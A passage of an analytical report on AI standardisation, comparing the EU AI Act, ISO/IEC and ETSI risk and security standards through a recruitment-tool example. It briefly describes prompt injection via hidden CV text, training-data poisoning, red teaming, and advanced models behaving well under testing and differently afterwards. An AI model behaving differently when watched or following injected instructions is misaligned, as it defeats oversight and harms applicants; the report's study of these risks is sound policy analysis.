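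The drafters also had to choose between two definitions of risk. ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

Suppose a firm sells a tool that screens job applicants. In a year, the tool assesses 10,000 qualified applicants, 500 of whom have a career gap because of illness. It wrongly rejects 30% of these 500 but only 5% of the others. Employers like the tool because it saves time, and the firm makes a good profit from it.

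The firm's managers first consider the risk to their own objective, which is profit. They estimate a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost €1 million, so the expected loss is €20,000. Retraining the model would cost €150,000, so they can record the risk, accept it and leave the tool unchanged. An auditor who checks whether the firm has followed its own process may find nothing wrong.

The calculation under the AI Act starts with the harm to applicants. The tool wrongly rejects 150 of the 500 people with a career gap. At the rate for everybody else, it would wrongly reject 25, so 125 people a year lose a fair chance of a job because they have been ill. The small chance of a lawsuit does not make this harm less likely. Article 9 of the Act requires the firm to eliminate or reduce such risks "as far as technically feasible" through the system's design. If retraining would work, the firm can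 hardly refuse on the grounds that it costs more than the expected lawsuit. The firm may ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable only after it has reduced the risk.

According to Gornet, who draws on an analysis by two legal scholars, the European Parliament had proposed a weaker duty to reduce risks only as far as "reasonably possible". This would have let providers weigh costs against benefits. The final wording refers to technical feasibility, so the state of the art will largely determine what providers must do.

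Under the ISO definition, a company can take harm to applicants into account by making fair treatment one of its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires it to assess the consequences for individuals and society, but the company has considerable freedom to decide how much those consequences matter. Under the Act, harm to applicants counts whether or not the company has made avoiding it an objective.

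### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission also objected to the purpose of the system in ISO/IEC 42001. A company uses ISO/IEC 42001 to manage its AI in line with its own aims, while Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance with the Act.

One of Gornet's interviewees explained that the ISO standard sets no thresholds. The organisation defines its own performance requirements, documents them and shows that it has met them, and a certification auditor checks whether it has reached the goals it chose. This makes sense for a document that any organisation in the world may use, since fixed technical limits would not suit everyone and would soon be out of date, but it is a poor basis for a presumption of conformity. If the recruitment firm aimed only for a low average error rate, it could reach its goal and still reject 30% of the applicants who had been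 ill.

Gornet gives a slightly different account of the rejection, in which the consumer representative says the Commission warned JTC 21 that ISO/IEC 42001 alone did not satisfy Article 9, on risk management. The Commission's own explanation concerns Article 17 and is better evidence of what it decided. The two accounts are compatible because Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the Article 9 risk management system, so a standard with the wrong concept of risk would cause problems under both articles.

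Small firms also objected that ISO/IEC 42001 assumes an organisation with several specialised teams, such as legal and technical departments, which a start-up cannot afford. An academic interviewee warned that it could put small companies out of business if it became the standard way to comply with the Act.

JTC 21 adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard and wrote EN 18286 for the EU AI Act. The full title of EN 18286 ends with "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". A company can use both standards, and a catalogue entry for EN 18286 lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a related document. But a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

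Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that EN 18286 was meant to provide a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. A provider that follows the standard has shown that it runs a suitable management system. Article 9 covers whether the provider has reduced the risk of discrimination far enough, and the standard for that article was still a draft.

### What the risk management draft requires

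That draft, prEN 18228, follows the Act's concept of risk. DIN's summary states that it is not meant for managing risks to organisations, so a provider could not use it to justify the recruitment tool by pointing to the low cost of a lawsuit.

StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, a summary on an EU-funded site about IT standards, describes the draft standard's process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work, repeating these steps throughout the system's life. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) adds that the draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

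The provider assesses how severe a violation of rights would be. The published summaries do not mention any duty to consult the people affected or to ask an equality body or another outside expert for an opinion, or any qualifications for the person who makes the assessment.

That person will often be an engineer or a compliance manager, and severity is difficult to judge from inside a company. The recruitment firm may consider one wrongful rejection a minor harm because the applicant can apply elsewhere. But if twenty employers in the same city use the tool, it may wrongly reject the same applicant twenty times and leave them unemployed for a year. Somebody who advises disabled jobseekers would probably think of this at once, but the firm's data may not show it because each employer sees only its own applicants.

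Gornet points out that the fewer people a risk affects, the less likely an assessor is to identify it, and that companies often have too little data about minorities to measure it well. The draft's attention to vulnerable people may help, but much will depend on whether providers have to look for such harms or only consider the ones they already know about.

The draft requires providers to establish "objective criteria" for acceptable risk, but according to DIN it does not specify acceptable levels, either for rights or for anything else. The word "objective" may still constrain providers, because a provider that has written down its criteria in advance cannot easily change them after a bad test result, and an authority can ask how it chose them. But a provider could still choose criteria that are precise and measurable yet much too lenient.

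National bodies put the draft to public enquiry in 2026. The Lithuanian Standards Board accepted comments from 15 May to 14 July, and DIN accepted comments on a German and English version from 11 September to 11 November.

### Why nobody has set a threshold

An unsigned, undated forum post about the CEN-CENELEC standard appeared on the StandICT site, where participants in JTC 21 also look for help. The writer says that there are many methods for deciding how much risk to health and safety is acceptable, but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking. If a system wrongly rejects a student from an education programme, it may violate the right to education, and the system's benefits to others cannot usually make up for that. The writer asks readers to suggest methods.

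One anonymous post cannot establish what the working group knew, but it is consistent with the draft, which does not specify acceptable levels. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed standards experts and civil society groups. It concluded more broadly that lawmakers expect standards to clarify the Act's requirements, but that neither the Act nor the standards are likely to settle the difficult legal and political questions behind them.

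Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because a committee that wanted to limit discrimination would first have to choose a measure of fairness, and the common measures can contradict each other. Gornet gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its critics found that it treated Black defendants unfairly by one measure, and its maker answered that it was fair by another.

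Both can be right, as in a hypothetical case with two groups of 100 people, where 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. The software labels 50 people in group A as dangerous, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled people who do reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of reoffenders whom the software labels | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
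| Share of harmless people whom the software labels by mistake | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The software looks perfectly fair by the first two measures, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely as one in group B to be labelled dangerous. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect system can give them equal figures on all three measures. A committee that wrote one measure into a standard would therefore be deciding which kind of unfairness providers may leave in place. Knowing more statistics would help its members understand that decision, but they could not use statistics alone to make it.

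### Can a committee standardise a right?

Some critics conclude that standards should not address fundamental rights. According to Gornet, the European Parliament has taken this position, and the consumer body ANEC has advised against using harmonised standards to define or apply fundamental rights. The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue that people can observe and measure safety risks, whereas rights are political constructs. A court decides whether somebody has violated a right by examining the particular case, including the reason for the interference and whether it was proportionate. A committee that fixes an acceptable level of discrimination in advance does so without examining particular cases, and it treats a certain number of violations as normal.

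Safety standards also involve value choices, so they differ less from standards on fundamental rights than this argument suggests. A committee that sets the strength of a seat belt accepts that some people will still die. But societies have had a long time to get used to such choices, and seat belts fail in much the same way in every country. People disagree much more about what counts as discrimination, and the answer depends on the situation.

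Several of Gornet's interviewees had another answer to the critics. They agreed that a committee cannot standardise a right, but thought it could standardise a procedure for protecting one. One expert said that such standards should create an environment in which people can make ethical decisions. Gornet largely agrees in the thesis, which builds on an earlier article, Gornet and Maxwell (2024), *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. A standard could set out how to assess the impact on rights, list the known measures of fairness and specify what a company must disclose. Courts would still decide whether the company had violated anybody's rights.

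This is a reasonable division of labour, and it asks committees to do what they are good at. But a company can follow a procedure carefully without changing anything. Gornet cites research on New York's rules for automated hiring tools, which require bias audits and publication of the results. Suppliers published the results, but biases remained because the rules did not oblige anyone to correct them. The AI Act is stricter, since Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as well as report them. But under prEN 18228, the provider chooses the criteria for deciding when it has reduced them enough.

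The committee can write a demanding procedure without setting a threshold for acceptable discrimination. The procedure could require the recruitment firm to report error rates separately for people with career gaps, explain its choice of fairness measure, and show that it had tried the less discriminatory versions of its model. It could also require the firm to consult disabled jobseekers before rating the severity of a wrongful rejection, and to record why it rejected any of their advice. To write such a procedure, the committee needs drafters who know which questions an equality lawyer would ask and who can keep attending meetings long enough to keep those questions in the text.

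## How does the ISO/IEC committee on AI divide risk among its specialists?

SC 42, the international committee on AI, relies on national bodies to nominate people who understand discrimination, data or security, as JTC 21 does. But it can also turn to other ISO and IEC committees, some of which have studied a particular hazard for decades. When it lacks knowledge of a subject, it often forms a joint working group with a committee that has it. In September 2025, it had six active joint working groups and five working groups of its own.

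### Members and groups

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating countries, which vote on drafts, and 26 observing countries. About a third are developing countries. More than 800 experts work on the committee's projects, and about 250 attend a typical plenary meeting, half of them online. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat. Wael Diab of the United States has chaired SC 42 since its creation and, according to ISO, will remain chair until the end of 2027.

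| Group | Subject and partner committee | Convenors' countries |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Ireland |
| WG 2 | Data | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China |
| JWG 2 | Testing, with the software engineering committee (SC 7) | United Kingdom (both) |
| JWG 3 | Health informatics, with ISO/TC 215 | Japan (for SC 42) |
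| JWG 4 | Functional safety, with the industrial control committee (IEC SC 65A) | Italy (for SC 42) |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing, with ISO/TC 37 | France, South Africa |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment, with ISO CASCO | Switzerland, Australia |
| JWG 7 | Financial systems, with ISO/TC 68 | Ireland, United States |

The committee, SC 42, divides responsibility for risk among its working groups. WG 3 deals with bias, robustness and explainability, while WG 1 is responsible for ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems, and ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment. The risk management standard, ISO/IEC 23894, probably grew out of a German proposal that SC 42 discussed in 2018 as a trustworthiness topic.

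A few people work on several of these projects. Peter Deussen of Germany edited ISO/IEC 23894 and later ISO/IEC 42005. Adam Leon Smith of the United Kingdom, who has also explained the European quality management standard, co-convenes the testing group and has edited texts on bias and logging. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists each editor's country but not their employer, so outsiders have the same difficulty finding out who editors work for as they do with JTC 21.

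### How two committees wrote about functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly to danger, for example by stopping a press when a worker reaches into it. IEC SC 65A is responsible for the basic functional safety standard, IEC 61508, which sets out how engineers can show that a safety function is reliable enough.

SC 42 set up a liaison with SC 65A in October 2019. In April 2020 it approved a project on AI and functional safety, but assigned the work to its own trustworthiness group. A year later it invited SC 65A to comment on the draft. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the project covered AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

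A factory robot illustrates all these uses. A camera and a neural network might stop the robot's arm when somebody comes too close. AI might instead steer the arm, with an ordinary light barrier to cut the power. Engineers might also use AI to design the barrier's control circuit.

SC 65A's experts know how to assess the light barrier, and they can largely do so without understanding the model that steers the arm. The camera is harder to assess. Suppose the stop function is allowed to fail in at most one of every 1,000 emergencies. If it passes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it meets the limit, provided the tests resemble real emergencies. That is a fair assumption for a relay that fails at random, but a neural network might miss every person in a reflective vest. If nobody wore one during the tests, the network could pass all 3,000, and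 the arm could then injure the first worker who does.

A useful safety requirement for the camera needs both industrial-control and machine-learning experts. The industrial-control experts supply the limit and know how to prove that a function meets it, while the machine-learning experts know why a long series of successful tests can be misleading.

ISO and IEC published the first result, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. By then the committees had formed a joint group, which SC 42 approved in April 2023 and SC 65A confirmed in July. The group is writing ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It is a technical specification, which can contain requirements but does not have the status of a full international standard. In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 expected to vote on the drafts jointly with SC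 65A and JTC 21 within a year, and the series to be published within three. The requirements will therefore arrive at least six years after the two committees' first formal link.

SC 42 administers the joint group, but the group's work follows SC 65A's vocabulary. The project's scope starts from the "safety related function", a concept from industrial control, and covers where AI is involved in it. Like the AI Act, IEC 61508 defines risk in terms of harm, which suits a robot that may crush somebody's hand. The standard's wider method is less helpful for a recruitment tool that works as intended but treats people unfairly, because no safety function has failed.

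### Testing, health and security

In the testing group, the AI committee had more influence over the framing. One of the group's drafts began as part 11 of the software committee's testing series, but in October 2024 SC 42 moved it into a new series, ISO/IEC 42119, "Testing of AI". SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) says the group wanted to address people who work on AI as well as professional testers, and to show that the work was truly joint.

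The health informatics group has drawn on its medical knowledge to choose subjects that a general AI committee might overlook. In 2024, it proposed a report on whether models still work when hospitals use them for new groups of patients, which it called a major concern in healthcare. A joint group lets the engineer from the emergency-department example, who knew that models can fail this way, work with people who know which errors can kill patients. The health experts also wanted their own document on functional safety, because they thought its meaning depends on the field and the use. By 2025, the group was planning a risk management framework for healthcare software that is not a medical device.

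The group left ethics off its list of recommended projects. It thought healthcare might have more mature ethical requirements than SC 42's general documents, but believed other bodies already covered healthcare's requirements adequately. It suggested that health experts could add to the general documents. Medicine has long experience with consent and with research on vulnerable people, so SC 42 may have missed some of the most useful knowledge its partner had.

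SC 42 works with SC 27, the ISO/IEC committee on information security and privacy, through an "enhanced liaison" rather than a joint group. A small group in SC 42 manages the liaison. When SC 27 studied the effect of AI on privacy in 2019, for example, SC 42 asked its own trustworthiness group to send comments. This arrangement lets security specialists keep control of security texts.

It also makes problems that fall between the two subjects easier to miss. A company might protect its recruitment tool from hidden instructions by rejecting every CV that contains invisible text. But accessible documents often contain invisible descriptions of images for blind readers, so the filter might reject disabled applicants and others who make their CVs accessible. A security expert may consider the filter a success, and an expert on bias may never look at it. Under a liaison, somebody has to notice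 the problem and send a comment, whereas a joint group would at least have both experts working on the same document.

### What the main risk documents ask for

ISO and IEC use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Two of SC 42's three main texts on risk are full international standards but contain only recommendations.

| Document | What an organisation does | Status |
|---|---|---|
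| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks from AI | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Runs a management system for AI, including risk and impact assessments | Requirements; auditors can certify against it |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Assesses and records how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society | Guidance |

**ISO/IEC 23894** keeps the structure of ISO 31000, the general risk management standard written by another committee, ISO/TC 262, and adds material specific to AI. SC 42 established a liaison with that committee at the 2018 meeting where it discussed the German proposal. The standard's annexes list possible objectives for an organisation, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and sources of risk, such as poor training data, a high degree of automation and a lack of transparency. The objectives also include "AI expertise", because AI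 projects need specialists from several disciplines.

SC 42 borrowed from TC 262 and took over its definition of risk, which starts from an organisation's objectives, whereas the functional safety group starts from harm. Neither definition is wrong in its own field, but a company that uses both ISO/IEC 23894 and the functional safety texts has to notice that "risk" means something different in each.

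**ISO/IEC 42001** requires an organisation to set up a repeatable process for assessing AI risks. The organisation then chooses controls, such as checking data quality or recording how a system works, compares them with the standard's list, and justifies omitting any control on that list. Management must approve the risks that remain. The organisation must separately assess the consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and society, and take the results into account in its risk assessment. It must also decide what competence its staff need, with little direction from the standard, and make sure they have it.

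**ISO/IEC 42005** explains how to carry out such an impact assessment. In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 describes the standard as guidance that covers a system's intended and foreseeable uses throughout the system's life.

The recruitment firm would need to do an impact assessment to get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor could refuse the certificate if the firm had never considered how its tool affects applicants. But the firm would not have to follow the method in ISO/IEC 42005. It could write its own shorter assessment that never mentions career gaps, and the auditor would need to know something about recruitment to notice the omission.

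### Did SC 42 keep ethics out of its binding texts?

When ISO's management board considered the plan for SC 42 in 2017, it excluded "societal concerns" from the committee's programme. At its first meeting, in April 2018, SC 42 asked the board to lift the exclusion, and the board agreed. The committee assigned the work "for now" to WG 3, on trustworthiness, and WG 4, on use cases, rather than creating a separate group.

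In 2019, WG 3 began an overview of ethical and societal concerns, ISO/IEC TR 24368, as a technical report, so nobody can fail an audit for ignoring it. SC 42 later proposed further work on ethics, again as guidance. In October 2024, it agreed to ballot a proposal for an example template that companies could use to document the ethical implications of an AI application. Germany and the United Kingdom objected, and Australia and Brazil abstained. The resolutions do not record their reasons, and the objectors may simply have thought the template duplicated ISO/IEC 42005.

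This history gives some support to the suspicion that SC 42 put ethics in a format that companies could ignore. However, the committee also started with technical reports on robustness, bias and functional safety, so its choice of format in 2019 was not specific to ethics. Its later work is more revealing, because ethics stayed with guidance and examples while functional safety and bias moved from reports to technical specifications. The functional safety specification has a part called "Requirements", and the one on bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, describes ways to reduce bias.

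The strongest evidence against the suspicion is that ISO/IEC 42001 requires organizations to assess how their AI affects people, although SC 42 left the methods to guidance. A practical reason is that the committee writes for countries with very different laws and, unlike JTC 21, cannot rely on one charter of rights. But a compulsory assessment may do little for an applicant whom the tool has wrongly rejected if the company can carry it out badly.

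### Plans for agents and advanced models

In the year to September 2025, SC 42 added work areas including risks in generative AI, AI incident reporting and the resilience of AI systems. None specifically concerns frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Incident reporting could still help with the shortage of expertise, because drafters would learn from failures that others had already seen.

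Two working groups included AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, in their plans. WG 2 intended to look within a year at how to manage the data agents use. WG 4 expected to identify possible projects on agents within three years, although companies were already selling agents when it wrote this. WG 5, the group on computational approaches, listed a "potential AGI related topic" for more than five years ahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The trustworthiness group seems better suited to address the risks of such a system, but WG 5 may have been thinking only of the system's computing methods.

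The testing group has moved faster. In 2024, it was discussing a proposal on red teaming for large language models, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. On 20 April 2026, Singapore announced a proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, as it opened an SC 42 plenary with more than 250 experts. The 2025 plan had reserved part 8 for testing systems that continue to learn while in use, and had placed that work more than five years away. A national body willing to do the work can apparently change the committee's priorities within months.

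Adam Leon Smith and Stuart Reid are the testing group's convenors for SC 42 and the software committee. Such a group is well placed to specify how a company should plan a red-teaming exercise, record the results and repeat it after changing the model. But expertise in software testing is not enough to judge some of the results. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious, for example, somebody has to judge whether the instructions would work and whether a novice could learn anything from them that isn't in a textbook.

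### Whom could SC 42 ask about dangerous capabilities?

According to ISO, more than 70 ISO and IEC committees can read SC 42's documents, including those on lifts, photography and cinematography. ISO's biotechnology committee, TC 276, is not among them, although it is active. A list of new projects from ISO (2026) shows that it proposed work in June on proteins, cell cultures and gene delivery. Its experts could probably tell whether a laboratory procedure is realistic, but they mostly write about the quality of biological materials and data, and have had little reason to study misuse.

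Another ISO committee, TC 212, which wrote the ISO 35001 standard on managing biological risks in laboratories, also has no liaison with SC 42. TC 212's knowledge of accidents and of securing dangerous material would be useful, though it concerns people who already have a laboratory. A joint group might combine the two committees' knowledge, but it would still need specialists in how much practical help a model gives.

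SC 42 is better placed to assess cyberattacks because it already works with SC 27. Security experts can judge whether a software weakness found by a model is serious. They usually treat the AI system as something to protect from attackers, so they would have to adapt their approach to cases where the model itself may carry out the attack.

No committee on ISO's list specialises in the tendencies of advanced models, such as behaving well during a test and differently afterwards. TC 69, which deals with statistical methods and has a liaison with SC 42, could help to design tests. But the calculation for the robot's camera assumes that the network behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, and advanced models may not. The people who study this problem work mainly in AI companies, universities and research institutes. SC 42 has liaisons with a few outside organisations, such as MLCommons,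 which develops AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI, but ISO lists no government AI safety institute among them.

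## Where did ETSI's security requirements for AI come from?

SC 42 leaves most security questions to specialists on another committee. ETSI's security specialists have their own AI committee, the Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI). Its best-known product is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European Standard on protecting AI systems from attack. The committee wrote little of it; most of the text comes from a British ministry, which had worked from guidelines by British and American security agencies.

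### The agencies and the ministry

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which advises companies that build AI systems. Agencies from 18 countries, including the UK and the US, endorsed it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Stanford Center for AI Safety were among the 17 organisations that contributed to it.

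The agencies therefore had access to people who study how models misbehave on their own, but they put tests for safety and fairness outside the scope of the guidelines. They did tell companies to consider the effects on users and wider society if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly", which includes failures without an attacker.

In May 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned the guidelines into a published draft code of practice with 12 principles. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* also sets out the research behind the draft. The security company Mindgard had collected 45 recommendations from 67 publications. Another study had found 22 attacks on AI systems, only a few of them outside the laboratory. In a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specifically for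 AI.

All this evidence concerned attacks on AI. DSIT left out safety and the security risks that stem from AI, such as criminals using a model to help them break into a bank. It explained that other parts of government were working on both.

The consultation ran for twelve weeks and drew 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported a British code followed by a global standard, and at least 83% supported each principle. Organisations sent 68% of the responses, and about 39 individuals sent the rest. Of those individuals, 44% worked mainly in cybersecurity or IT and 20%, or about eight people, were academics. These figures are good evidence that security professionals found the draft workable, but weak evidence that it covered the right risks.

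Half of the 100 respondents who answered a question about omissions thought something was missing. Many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias and safety, and DSIT rejected these as out of scope. It replied that other parts of the ministry dealt with those subjects, and that the AI Safety Institute, the government's body for testing advanced models, studied the most severe risks, including systems that evade human oversight. In a provision about protecting data, DSIT replaced "safety" with "security" to clarify the scope.

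This division made sense in Britain because someone else was responsible for what the security team left out. But the team then took only its own part to ETSI.

DSIT published the final code in January 2025, with a thirteenth principle on disposing of models and data. It chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the department hired John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write the guide on applying the code. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version.

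### The committee that received the code

ETSI began working on AI security in 2019 with an industry group, the forerunner of TC SAI. Alex Leadbeater of BT chaired the group, with vice-chairs from the NCSC and Huawei, according to ETSI (2020). The NCSC thus helped lead ETSI's work on AI security nearly four years before publishing its guidelines.

ETSI (2023) reported that TC SAI took over in December 2023 and elected Scott Cadzow as chair. In *6G and Security and AI*, Cadzow describes an engineering career that includes radio, transport, health and public-safety networks, and about 100 ETSI standards. The vice-chairs are George Sharkov, Alec Brusilovsky and Li Tieyan, who had been Huawei's vice-chair in the earlier group. An ETSI leaflet (2026) names them but not their current employers. It lists network operators, manufacturers, end users, governments and regulators as the kinds of members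 the committee has.

A company that joins ETSI can send its own engineers to TC SAI to speak for the company, whereas JTC 21 lists engineers under the country that nominated them. This makes a company's influence easier to see at ETSI. The company also doesn't have to defend its position first in a national committee, where a consumer group or trade union might object. Public authorities can join ETSI too, and DSIT planned from the start to submit the code itself.

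In workshop slides titled *AI Security Standards*, the chair complains of "scare stories" inspired by fiction, citing Skynet and HAL 9000 (Cadzow, 2025). Both are machines that turn on people without a human attacker, an exaggerated version of a risk that AI safety researchers take seriously. The chair calls for a rational discussion and doesn't dismiss that research, so the slides are weak evidence of bias. They suggest, though, that the committee did not expect to write requirements about such behaviour.

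### What ETSI changed

ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, on 23 April 2025, less than twelve weeks after DSIT published the code. The project must have been under way by January, because DSIT included the specification's number in its announcement that month.

| Subject | DSIT's draft, May 2024 | DSIT's code, January 2025 | ETSI's standard, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
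| Analysing threats | Could include components that behave unexpectedly, and effects on wider society | Should address attacks such as poisoned data | Same as the code |
| Testing by developers | Must include a security assessment and show that models perform as intended | Must include a security assessment | Same as the code |
| Who counts as a developer | Anyone who creates an AI model or system | Also anyone who adapts one | Same as the code, with a note that developers can be "providers" under the EU AI Act |

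The committee mostly adapted the text for use outside Britain. For example, end-users in DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) include "UK consumers", and ETSI deleted "UK". DSIT had already made the cuts that matter most for AI risk. After some respondents called the testing provisions too prescriptive and pointed out that no international framework for adversarial testing existed, DSIT dropped the duty to show that models perform as intended, which would have applied to a model that failed without any attack. It moved some other deleted material into the guide, which companies do not have to follow.

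ETSI also kept wording that no longer made sense. Its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", and its definition of "affected entities" covers people who are *not* directly affected by AI systems or by decisions based on them. A rejected job applicant is directly affected but doesn't use the employer's recruitment tool, so the applicant seems to be neither an end-user nor an affected entity. The "not" was probably a slip, because DSIT had created the category partly for people who feel the effects of AI. ETSI added a mistake of its own in the provision on protecting sensitive data, which refers readers to the clause on supply chains for details, although the rule about keeping training data in separate environments is in the clause on infrastructure.

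National standards bodies voted on the text between 8 September and 8 December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes this as a rigorous procedure in which bodies from more than 30 countries gathered comments from industry, governments and academia. It also credits experts from JTC 21, SC 27 and SC 42. But the three slips remained in the text, and the December version has 72 provisions, the same number ETSI (2025) counted in April. The slips do little harm to the security advice, but they indicate that few people read the definitions with an affected person in mind.

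### How the standard works

EN 304 223 covers an AI system from design to disposal. Its 13 principles contain 72 provisions. Of these, 49 include at least one requirement, marked by "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Staff training, design, threats, human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Secure development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 |
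| Secure deployment | Communication with users | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | Updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

Most provisions specify who must act. The main groups are developers, who create or adapt a system; system operators, who run it; and data custodians, who control the data. In the recruitment example, the firm that sells the tool is the developer and the employer that installs it is the system operator.

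If the tool can read CVs, see managers' calendars and send email, it falls under Provision 5.1.2-6, which covers AI systems that interact with other systems. The provision requires both the firm and the employer to ensure that the tool has only the permissions it needs for its function, and that somebody has assessed the risks of granting them.

An assessor could check this in an afternoon by listing the tool's permissions in the email and calendar settings, asking which function needs each one, and looking for a written risk assessment. If the tool can delete messages but only needs to send them, the employer has broken the provision. The assessor could confirm this by using the tool's account to delete a test message. The assessor does not need to know how the model works, which is an advantage in a standard for thousands of companies.

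The provision is less useful when the function itself is the problem. An employer that wants the tool to reject applicants without human approval can say the tool needs permission to send rejections. An assessor could ask to see the risk assessment but would have no limit to compare it with. ETSI was still developing a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity when techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported on the standard.

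### Where security stops

ETSI's scope clause, like DSIT's code, treats "AI security" as a subset of cybersecurity. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) explains that many researchers distinguish security, which deals with deliberate attacks on a system, from safety, which deals with unintended failures. The two fields also use different methods, since a safety researcher may have no adversary to consider.

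The boundary also affects what "risk" means. EN 304 223 defines risk assessment as dealing with threats to "the security or functionality of an AI system". The assessment can include harm to people as a consequence of such a threat, whereas the AI Act starts from that harm. System operators may also consider the cost of a control and their "corporate risk tolerance". An employer could therefore reason much as the recruitment firm did when it compared the price of retraining its model with the expected cost of a lawsuit.

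Poisoned data is a problem the drafters understand well. For example, someone might plant web pages so that a model trained on them favours graduates of one university. Developers must document where they obtained public training data and how they used it, and the standard recommends recording each page's address and the date. A developer who later hears that a website was poisoned can then check whether the model was trained on it. Security specialists already trace faulty software components this way. The provision warns that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, "if at all".

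Injected instructions, such as white text hidden in a CV, are another familiar attack. The standard's introduction mentions this threat, but none of the 72 provisions does. Several provisions still help. Developers must check and clean inputs, and limiting the system's permissions reduces the damage if an injected instruction gets through. Developers should also evaluate whether a model's outputs give users "unintended influence over the system".

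Even if nobody attacks the tool, its instructions to keep managers' calendars manageable could lead it to tell applicants with career gaps that the job has gone. It would be using only the email permission it needs. The employer must log what the tool does, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour. Four of the five provisions on human responsibility are also recommendations, as are three of the four on monitoring. One requirement that could apply is that developers and operators must design systems to withstand "AI system failure", but the standard doesn't define failure, and the tool might appear to be working perfectly.

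Dangerous capabilities are even further outside the scope of the requirements. No provision requires a developer to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. ETSI lists OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which describes the company's approach to testing for such capabilities, only as background reading for the principle on secure design.

ETSI has a good defence of these limits. The title and scope clause both use the term "Cyber Security", and security engineers would have been working outside their field if they had written requirements on deceptive models or unfair rejections. TC SAI can cover other risks in other documents, since its remit on ETSI's *TC SAI* page includes "societal security and safety aspects". The committee has published a document on harm from generative AI, which Cadzow's slides describe as covering topics including deepfakes,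 disinformation and false answers. But the slides list it as a technical report, so companies would not have to follow it. The slides also include a proposal for a report on functional safety.

ETSI is more open to criticism for how it has promoted the standard than for the text itself. In the press release from ETSI (2026), Cadzow says the work gives organisations "full confidence" in AI that is trustworthy and resilient as well as secure. In a magazine article, ETSI goes further and claims that the principles protect "people, businesses, and societies". A hospital manager who read either statement could reasonably think that a compliant system had passed tests for harmful errors. The standard requires tests, but the only kind it specifies is a security assessment.

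There is little legal reason to rely on EN 304 223 in this way. According to Cadzow's slides, the Commission did not invite ETSI to write standards for the AI Act. JTC 21 is preparing the Act's cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists separately from ETSI's. When Estonia's standards body adopted the ETSI text, it entered "None" under related directives or regulations (EVS, 2025). ETSI has mapped its requirements to the Act and says they can support compliance, but a mapping gives no presumption of conformity. The standard is more likely to gain force through contracts. An employer that requires it in a tender would still have to ask the seller whether anyone has tested how the tool behaves when it is not under attack.

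## What does the IETF do with AI risks that are not protocol problems?

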